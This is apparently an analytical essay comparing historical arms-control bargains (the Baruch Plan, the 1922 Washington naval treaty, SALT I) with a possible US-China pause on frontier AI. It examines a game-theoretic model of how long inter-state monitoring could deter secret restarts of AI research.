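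The US proposed to give up its bombs in stages as the control system took effect. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb program, Soviet negotiators insisted on keeping the veto and on abolishing atomic weapons before any control authority came into being. They argued that the talks could not be fair while the US could use its monopoly to coerce others. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington from the Soviet press (Smith, 1946).

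Neither side would go first. If the Soviet Union had stopped its program and let in inspectors, it would have had no bomb and no knowledge of how to build one, while the US would still have had both if it later broke its word. If the US had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had only a Soviet promise, with no inspectors to check it.

The two governments also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Stalin had ordered a crash program on August 20, 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target date for the bomb of around the start of 1948, about a year and a half after Baruch spoke. American scientific and military experts had predicted that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1952, and probably later, according to Air & Space Forces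 Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

That is the mutual optimism described earlier. An American who counted on six more years of monopoly had little reason to give up the bombs early, and a Soviet leader who expected to break the monopoly in eighteen months had little reason to make concessions to end it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, twenty months later than it had planned, several years earlier than the CIA had projected, and slightly sooner than the four-year minimum Stimson had given.

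The UN commission adopted its report on the American Baruch Plan by 10 votes to 0 on December 30, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, expected Gromyko to oppose the ban on vetoes in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union never accepted the plan. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. Some people who worry about AI now study these talks as a missed chance. A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *you need to know about the Baruch Plan*, says the chance to create a central authority ended when the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

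The US may never have had a chance to negotiate limits on the Soviet program. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from Stalin's files on the Soviet position in late 1946. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Stimson's gentler approach would probably have had the same problem, since the Soviet crash program was already under way when he wrote. The US would have lost little by trying it, though, because it ended up with no limits on the Soviet program anyway.

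### What the monopoly bought

The US did gain from its atomic lead while it lasted, mostly outside the atomic talks. Holloway thinks the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to take on obligations such as the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which committed the US to defend Western Europe. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though those planes could not drop atomic bombs.

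The American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin concede more in negotiations. American officials hoped to find him more pliable at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but he told his diplomats to be stubborn because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. He called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness." Beijing's refusal of H200 chips in 2026 may have a similar motive, though it also protects a domestic industry, which Stalin's stubbornness did not.

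The US atomic monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The US had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. Holloway concludes that military planners on neither side thought the bomb could win a world war by itself in those years. If the US had tried to trade its monopoly for large concessions, it would have been offering something its own military planners did not think decisive.

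### Nuclear superiority as a "wasting asset," 1949 to 1954

After the Soviet test, the US still had far more bombs, and officials began to ask what they could do with the remaining lead and how long it would last. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied their answers in his article "A 'Wasting Asset'," which covers 1949 to 1954. He summarized part of that work in *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg 1999).

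The central document is *NSC 68*, a policy paper that a team under the State Department official Paul Nitze finished in April 1950. It warned that by 1954 or 1955 the Soviets could be strong enough to launch a surprise nuclear attack on the US. It argued that a large American buildup could delay the date when such an attack would be worthwhile for the Soviets. It also judged that eliminating atomic weapons would benefit the US in the long term, as one would expect from a government that was going to lose its lead.

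Trachtenberg reads *NSC 68* as a plan for pushing the Soviets out of territory they already held, rather than just holding them back, as most people remember it. On his reading, the US would build so much power that the Soviets would retreat without a fight. In the terms of the bargaining models, the US would rebuild its lead and use it before the lead shrank again.

The US did rearm. Its nuclear stockpile grew from about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 to more than 1,000 at the end of 1952, according to Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994), and in fiscal 1952 it spent about 3 percent of its national product on nuclear forces. But rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman's government had only weeks left in office. In January 1953, before Dwight Eisenhower became president, Nitze was already complaining that the country was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog."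 Eisenhower's government talked about rollback, cut military spending and, by the end of 1954, settled for a defensive policy.

The American lead in number of bombs grew throughout this period. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of 1949, and in 1952 it probably had a few dozen bombs to America's thousand, a gap about ten times as wide as in 1948. American officials still thought they were losing ground, because they cared about whether Soviet bombers could destroy American cities. That took a fixed number of bombs, and American bombs beyond the first few hundred did little to prevent it. The Soviet Union also tested thermonuclear weapons in 1953 and 1955, shortly after the American tests.

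Powell's condition, which compares the shift in power with what a deal can save, raises the question of why the US did not attack during these years. Many officers considered it. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes Air Force thinkers who argued that the only sure defense against bombers was to destroy them first, which ran against a strong American tradition of not starting wars. *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007) emphasizes that tradition as a norm that leaders and citizens shared. The Joint Chiefs' finding about the seventy cities suggests a simpler reason, that the US did not expect to win quickly or easily.

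Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of a later Trachtenberg book, Robert Jervis credits Trachtenberg with showing that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realized. Two of the three reviewers thought he pushed the argument too far. Jervis adds that leaders often improvise under pressure, so a historian can find more consistency in their papers than there was in their thinking. The same caution applies to inferring a long-term plan from Washington's or Beijing's moves since 2025.

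The US never secured a deal in exchange for its nuclear superiority. It lost its monopoly, rebuilt a large lead at great expense, and then did not use that lead for the purpose Nitze had in mind. Trachtenberg thinks few people today regret that, since the Cold War ended well anyway.

### Battleships and Pacific bases, 1922

The naval race after the First World War ended in a deal. In 1921 the US was building a fleet that would have been the strongest in the world. Britain had more ships, but many were old. Japan was trying to build sixteen modern capital ships (battleships and the faster, lighter-armored battlecruisers), and its navy took about a third of the national budget.

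If the naval race had continued and Congress had funded it, American shipyards would have put the United States further ahead of Japan every year. But Congress was tired of paying, so no one could be sure how much of the large American advantage in shipbuilding capacity would turn into ships. Both governments had reason to settle before they found out.

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction, and naming the ships that Britain and Japan should scrap in return. The treaty, signed on February 6, 1922, fixed the total tonnage that each country could eventually keep:

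| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 |

France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons of capital ships. The powers also agreed to lay down almost no new capital ships for ten years and to keep each ship for twenty years before replacing it.

Japan's naval staff had wanted seven tons for every ten American ones. Japan accepted six in return for Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands. The US could not fortify Guam or the Philippines, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were outside the freeze. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates during the conference, so Hughes knew Japan would accept six if it got the freeze.

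We can estimate what the freeze was worth. Naval planners of the time often assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand nautical miles it was from its base. Hawaii is about 3,400 nautical miles from Japan and Guam about 1,350. An American fleet of strength 5 would then arrive off Japan with a strength of about 3.3 from Hawaii, or 4.3 from a proper base at Guam.

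| | American strength near Japan | Japanese strength | Japan's share of American strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan gets 6 to 10, bases frozen | 3.3 | 3.0 | 91% |
| Japan gets 7 to 10, Guam fortified | 4.3 | 3.5 | 81% |
| Japan gets 6 to 10, Guam fortified | 4.3 | 3.0 | 70% |

By this crude rule, the freeze took away a fifth of the American fleet's strength, equal to three of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. Japan did better with the lower ratio and the frozen bases than it would have done with the ratio its navy wanted and an American fortress at Guam. The deal offset ships against geography, and both parts were slow to undo because a country needs years to replace a scrapped battleship or build a naval base.

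Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also thought Japan could not afford the alternative. He reasoned that Japan would have to borrow money to fight a modern war and that only the US could lend it. His naval adviser, Kato Kanji, thought the ratio was a humiliation and fought it for years.

### Why Japan left

The first problem with the 1922 treaty was that it capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan about 70 percent of the American total in these smaller ships, with equality in submarines. These were better terms than Japan had obtained in 1922.

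The actual balance had also moved in Japan's favor. Japan built nearly everything the treaties allowed, while the US built far less than it could have and did not authorize a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. Japan's government would have been content with this if it had cared only about the ratio.

But Japan's aims had changed. Kato Kanji's faction in the navy attacked the London treaty as a betrayal, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved it. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. The navy then purged the officers who had supported the treaties. Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the US, and when they refused, it gave the required two years' notice on December 29, 1934, and the Washington treaty ended on the last day of 1936.

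Leaving the naval treaties made Japan's position worse within a few years. The US passed a law in 1940 to enlarge its navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated in 1941 that their fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one and would fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. In the summer of 1941, the US, which supplied most of Japan's oil, also cut off sales, and the Japanese navy had stocks for perhaps two years. Japan's naval strength had become a wasting advantage, and in December Japan attacked. The declining ratio and the oil shortage both gave Japan reason to attack soon, so it is hard to say how much the ratio contributed by itself.

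### Unequal missile ceilings, 1972

In the mid-1960s the US had about 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about 300. The US then stopped adding launchers, while the Soviet Union added more than 200 a year and passed the US around 1970. On May 26, 1972, the two governments signed a five-year Interim Agreement in Moscow. It was the main limit on offensive weapons from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

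The agreement froze each side's land-based missile launchers at the number it had or was building, but did not state that number. By the American count, it was 1,054 for the US and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A protocol gave numbers for submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, frozen in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
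| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

The agreement thus allowed the Soviet Union 38 percent more launchers than the US. President Richard Nixon's government defended this by comparing the agreement with what would happen without it. The US had no program that could add launchers before the late 1970s, and the Soviet Union was adding them every month. The freeze therefore stopped a Soviet lead from growing without blocking anything the US had planned to build.

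The last row of the table shows what offset the smaller number of American launchers. The US had begun to deploy missiles with *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles* (MIRVs), warheads that can each be sent to a different target. The Minuteman III, deployed on land from 1970, carried three, and the Poseidon, deployed on submarines from 1971, usually carried about ten. The Soviet Union had not tested any MIRVs. The US also had far more bombers, which the agreement left out. In total, it had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1972.

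According to the historian John Maurer, quoted in Gavin (2019), *Rethinking the Bomb*, American leaders deliberately pursued a "holistic offset strategy" of racing in the technologies where they were ahead while using arms control to limit the areas where the Soviets were strong. Gavin adds that the US accepted equal numbers of weapons only reluctantly and kept seeking better ones.

The two governments also signed a treaty the same day limiting missile defenses. Soviet leaders feared American technology in this area, but in 1969 the Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American program. The US therefore traded away something it might soon have lost anyway.

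### The offset erodes

With 1,710 launchers against the Soviet Union's 2,358, the US would stay ahead in missile warheads only while its missiles carried on average more than 1.38 times as many warheads as Soviet ones. They easily did in 1972, but the Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around the end of 1974, less than three years into a five-year agreement.

Soviet missiles were also bigger, so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had learned how. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for its heaviest missile, which could carry ten warheads, for a total of 3,080. The whole American land-based force carried 2,154, with three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and one on each of 504 older missiles. The higher Soviet limit on launchers had looked harmless while each launcher meant one warhead, but after 1975 each could mean several.

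The US might have kept its lead in MIRVs longer with a different deal. In 1970 it proposed to ban their testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production but allow tests, which would have let it catch up on the technology. Each government's offer would have frozen the balance where that government wanted it, and neither pressed hard for a compromise. Henry Kissinger, who ran the talks for Nixon, said in late 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

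Congress objected to the unequal numbers before the offset had begun to erode. Senator Henry Jackson attached an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the US with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Nixon accepted the amendment. It did not legally bind the president, but it showed both governments that the Senate was unlikely to ratify another unequal treaty.

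President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974, thirty months after SALT I. Each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. These ceilings would require the Soviet Union to retire some weapons and allow the US to add some. In return, the US dropped its demand for deep cuts in heavy Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union stopped asking for compensation for American aircraft based in Europe.

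By accepting an equal ceiling on MIRVed missiles, the US gave up most of what remained of its offset. It already planned to have 1,046 of these missiles, while the Soviet Union had barely started and could now build up to 1,320. But the Soviet Union was going to build them anyway, and the ceiling at least limited how many.

Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed a full treaty along these lines, SALT II, in 1979. Nitze, convinced that the Soviets were gaining strength, had been attacking Carter's policy for years, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in his biography. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and it never ratified the treaty. Both sides still mostly kept to the limits for several years.

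Limits on launchers did not stop the growth in warheads. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010) shows that each side's deployed strategic warheads peaked at well over 10,000 in the late 1980s.

### Dealing or waiting

| | Side likely to lose ground | What it did | What happened to the balance | How the bargain ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
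| Atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | United States | Offered to disarm last, after inspection was in place | Monopoly ended in four years | No deal |
| Washington treaty, 1922–1936 | Japan, if the US kept building | Took a lower ratio for frozen bases | Moved toward Japan while the treaty held, then sharply against it | Japan left after its aims changed |
| SALT I, 1972–1977 | United States, in launchers and later in MIRVs | Accepted fewer launchers and kept MIRVs free | Offset gone in about three years | Equal ceilings replaced it |

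Japan and, in 1972, the US both did fairly well by making deals. Japan got a stronger position near its own coast than it could have paid for, though it later squandered it. The US stopped a Soviet buildup that it was not going to match. Waiting turned out badly for the US in the atomic case, but this is weaker evidence against waiting than it seems. The Soviet Union may not have wanted any deal on offer, and if so, the US can't have lost much by waiting.

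Shifts in the military balance seem to have done less damage to arms agreements than changes in what governments wanted. The US and the Soviet Union renegotiated as the American lead in MIRVs eroded, and limits stayed in place. But once Japan's government changed its aims in Asia, no ratio that Britain and the US could accept would have kept it in the naval treaties. The two causes are hard to separate, though. Japanese officers resented the naval ratio long before 1934, and their campaign against it helped them take control of the navy. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate, but many senators already thought its terms favored Moscow.

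The differences between the atomic case and the two treaties may be more useful than the similarities. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from an Oxford research group, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The treaties fit that claim, since navies that gave up battleships could build cruisers and carriers, and governments that froze launchers could add warheads. The atomic bomb had no substitute in 1946. If advanced AI has none either, limits on chips may be easier to agree on than limits on AI itself, because a developer short of chips can still look for better training methods.

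### How far three cases can support a rule

Three cases can't establish how often early deals work. These were chosen because they are famous and the governments bargained in the open, so they leave out shifts in power that passed without talks and offers that governments made privately and then dropped. The US is a party to all three, and Congress had a large influence on each. A set that included more countries might suggest a different conclusion.

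These cases also don't settle how much a lead is worth. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes that nuclear superiority gave anyone leverage. It reexamines the crises that supporters of superiority usually cite, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969. If it is right, the American lead of the 1950s was worthless for bargaining even before it shrank, and the disappointment of Nitze's plan was to be expected. Stalin's behavior in London supports this view. SALT I counts somewhat against it, since the Soviets accepted a freeze while they were building fast, although they may have wanted recognition as an equal more than they feared American warheads.

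The cases are better for showing what can happen, which doesn't require a large sample. An offset can erode before the agreement that depends on it ends. A government can leave a deal whose terms have been shifting in its favor. Two governments can misjudge the end of a lead by years, one expecting it too early and the other too late. Each of these has a clear parallel in a five-year exchange of chips for minerals.

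### Where AI differs

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons has become common. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested an American regulator modeled on the one for nuclear plants. It then discussed the differences between AI and nuclear technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the years 1944 to 1951. The problem they described, how to prevent destructive uses and an arms race while still sharing the benefits, sounds much like today's.

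Private firms hold most of the American advantage. Hughes could offer to scrap 30 warships because the navy owned them or had ordered them. An American president who agreed to a ceiling on compute would have to impose it on Nvidia's customers, who buy chips with their own money and earn income from them. Firms would lobby against such a ceiling much harder than shipyards did in 1922, and a company can sometimes move its data centers abroad. But chip sales already need licenses, so the government can bargain over access to chips even if it can't easily bargain over the quantity of compute.

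AI hardware also changes much faster. The Washington treaty kept a battleship in service for twenty years, so a ratio fixed in 1922 still described the fleets fairly well in 1930. By contrast, Nvidia's yearly output of compute may quadruple between 2026 and 2028. The MIRV lead is the closest match among these cases because it was a lead in quality that took the Soviet Union about five years to copy, and Huawei is around four years behind Nvidia. But the MIRV lead ended once the Soviet Union had MIRVs, while a country that reaches Nvidia's 2026 chips in 2030 will still be four years behind if Nvidia keeps improving. A fixed number in a chip deal would go out of date sooner than the SALT numbers did, so negotiators would need a shorter term or a formula that adjusts.

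AI capabilities would be harder to count than nuclear weapons in some ways. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that arms control depends on whether governments want it and on whether it is feasible. SALT I limited launchers and submarines partly because satellites could detect them, and left out warheads, which satellites could not detect inside a missile's nose. Satellites can also find a large data center, but they can't show how good its chips are or how much a new training method has improved the models that run on them. The balance is most likely to move unnoticed in the parts of an AI lead that nobody can count.

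The largest difference is probably trade. The US and the Soviet Union bought little from each other that either needed, so neither could do much harm by stopping sales. The US and China can harm each other by restricting chips and minerals, and have been doing so since 2025. That gives them more to exchange than Nixon and Brezhnev had. Japan's dependence on American oil is a worrying precedent. Kato Tomosaburo saw dependence on the US as a reason to make a deal, but twenty years later Japan's leaders chose to attack before the oil ran out. By then, Japan wanted an empire in China and the US had stopped selling it oil.

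## A model of how long an AI pause could hold

SALT I froze missile launchers but didn't limit warheads, which kept multiplying. An AI pause could have the same gap if both countries stopped training stronger models but went on adding chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long such a pause could last before one side could no longer respond in time to cheating by the other.

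The model is meant to test proposals like Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI is about as good as the top human experts, and resume in 2040, which delays superintelligence by ten years.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, estimates that they could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would move these to the audited data centers. The project calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. The post argues that China might agree because it is losing the race and would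 gain from an enforced tie.

Gan considers a larger breach, in which a country secretly restarts its whole research program.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from one point to the other in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's models and methods, which Gan calls *diffusion*. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

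If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. It therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. When u is 3.9, a lead of six months lasts 12. When u is 1, so that the follower makes half its progress by copying, the same lead lasts only 8.3 months.

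Nobody has measured these speeds. The figures of six and 12 months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which AI Futures Project guesses that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan inferred from those guesses what share of Chinese progress must come from diffusion.

During a pause, neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a secret program that starts a year into the pause begins twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

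### The price of watching

The follower's *response window* is the time the leader has to detect a secret restart and respond before the follower overtakes it. Gan asks how much monitoring would deter cheating within that window and whether the two countries would pay for it.

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that restarts undetected receives 3.2, and one that stays paused while its rival advances receives 0.6. If the leader catches the follower in time, the leader restarts too, and both receive 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

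Inspectors have to look harder to reach a 32 percent chance of detection when the window is shorter. Gan measures their effort as *m*, the average number of findings they would make per month if a country were cheating. Deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the amount it gains from pausing instead of racing. This limits *m* to 0.056, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

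| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring (racing pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9, the last point at which cooperation is *supportable*. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

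Deterring a government that weighs costs and benefits takes much less monitoring than making cheating fail. At the 32 percent threshold, a secret restart would still succeed about two times in three. A government that would accept no more than a 10 percent chance of its rival's secret restart succeeding would need about six times as much monitoring on the first day, and neither country would pay for that much in this example.

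### What moves the date

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If it cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained through month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. By then, so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to a pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its program after catching a cheater, cooperation could be sustained only through month 10.9, rather than month 18.9.

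The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Pausing would then be worth more and cheating would be less tempting, so cooperation could hold through month 25.5.

All of these dates fall before the end of Plan A's five-year pause, but the comparison is a little unfair to Plan A because Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compute in Plan A grows by 26 to 100 percent a year after 2034. If Gan's equations are refitted to this slower growth and everything else is unchanged, cooperation lasts until about month 35 at 100 percent growth, until about month 50 at the middle rate, and for all five years at 26 percent.

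Plan A's pause also starts at a different point. Gan's starts when AI can automate coding, while Plan A's starts at the other end of the model's range, where the same compute produces research ten times as fast.

### A smaller chip lead leaves less time

Closing the gap in chips shortens the window even if the gap in capability stays the same. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost the two countries could not start an agreement.

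The main example assumes a very weak follower, whose own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. That corresponds to an advantage of nearly 60 to 1 for the leader, but Parrack estimated the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. Unless Chinese developers use their chips much less effectively than American ones, the US could hold a pause for less than a year.

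The table below puts Rhodium Group's compute ratios into Gan's equations. It assumes that China is six months behind, uses its compute as effectively as the US does and gets the rest of its progress from diffusion.

| US compute relative to China's | Rhodium scenario | China's catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times | 2030, US enforces controls, Chinese production goes badly | 9.6 | 10 |
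| 12 times | 2027, US enforces controls | 8.9 | 7 |
| 7 times | 2027, Trump trades chip access | 8.0 | 4 |
| 5 times | 2030, US enforces and Chinese production goes well, or Trump trades and it goes badly | 7.4 | 2 |
| 3 times | 2030, Trump trades and Chinese production goes well | 6.6 | Never |

The model's estimates in months are unreliable because they depend on all its assumptions, but the direction is clear. If the American chip lead is a wasting advantage, the ability to maintain a pause shrinks with it, and a pause agreed in 2030 would need better or cheaper inspection than one agreed in 2027. Giving China chips in exchange for joining a pause would also make the pause harder to maintain.

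Plan A would narrow the chip gap. Forethought reports that the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. At a ratio below 2 to 1, the two countries could barely start an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, even with the slower compute growth. At half that cost, they could start one with equal compute. Plan A therefore depends heavily on good inspection at a low monitoring cost.

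The US lead depends on more than chips. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion would raise the catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would raise it to only 13.3 months. As long as China gets most of its progress by copying, American companies that stopped rivals from stealing or imitating their models could lengthen a pause at least as much as tighter chip controls would.

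### Does rough equality make limits possible?

Many arms control scholars would instead expect limits to become possible when rivals are about equal. SALT gives this view some support, since Moscow accepted a freeze after it had caught up in launchers, and the US Senate then insisted on equal ceilings. Goldstein and Salib's argument that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second also supports this view.

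Gan's model partly supports this. It separates equality in compute from equality in what each side stands to gain, and an agreement lasts longer if the weaker country has a large stake in it. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control that a race would decide, and the last supportable month is 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from an agreement that preserves those shares, so it is more tempted to cheat, and the last supportable month falls to 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to 2.9.

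A lead in compute would allow more time to respond, but it would probably also make the leader more likely to win a race, which would give the follower less reason to comply. Gan doesn't connect the two effects, and nobody knows which is larger. If the benefits of a deal could be shared separately from compute, the US might offer China a large share of them while the US still has a large chip lead. That would be easier in 2027 than in 2030 if the lead is shrinking.

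If the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. No amount of monitoring could then deter cheating unless winning requires a lead of some minimum size. Gan finds that equal rivals can never agree if a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive. They can cooperate through month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, and through month 22.8 if it takes 18.

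This may be why parity worked better for missiles. A few dozen hidden launchers would not have let either superpower disarm the other in the 1970s, so neither had to catch every violation quickly. Rough parity in AI would be similarly safe only if small leads gave little advantage.

### Other models of unequal rivals

In most other recent models, too, a close race is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose either to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

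When the two countries are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard may race because it sees a chance to overtake. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. If their fear of catastrophe falls between these levels, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. A wide lead therefore makes restraint easier only for the leader, which is a reason to want an agreement that binds the laggard too.

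*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The follower always races. The leader goes some distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This supports Gan's assumption that a follower will keep going when the leader stops alone. But if the companies are tied and not too far beyond what is safe, both pause, so equality can help in this model.

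Secrecy may explain part of the difference. Equally matched rivals in Gan's model fail to hold a pause because each could restart without the other knowing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, credits Fudenberg and Koh with showing that hidden capabilities make this kind of pacing harder to sustain. It also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that splitting an industry's resources among more competitors shifts them toward speed.

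Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant chips that could prove how their owners used them, they conclude that broad AI agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. Such chips could make monitoring much cheaper, which is also what helps most in Gan's model.

### Whether anyone would respond to cheating

Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that discovers it would rather respond than do nothing. In Gan's main example, the leader's payoff is 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. Those payoffs assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but the scenario that supplies the model's other numbers implies 80 percent, and at that risk the leader would rather wait. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly,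 and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

Plan A relies on a harsher threat. Each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy them, and its chips would need the other's regular permission to keep running. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because its rival would then destroy its data centers in return. To carry it out, a victim of cheating would have to accept enormous economic losses at once, and it might still lose the race if the cheater had already copied its best models elsewhere.

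The accumulated chips would also make a broken agreement more dangerous than no agreement. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By 2040, an explosion that would have lasted a year could be over within a day. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take nearly four days. Forethought would first pause the growth in chips instead. In Gan's model, that would stop the window from shrinking, although a country could still gain from better software.

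### What the dates depend on

The model's dates are not forecasts, because Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or strategic control, and chose the monitoring cost as an illustration. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is closer to 28 percent than to 80 percent, a pause is worth so little that the two countries would abandon it almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost.

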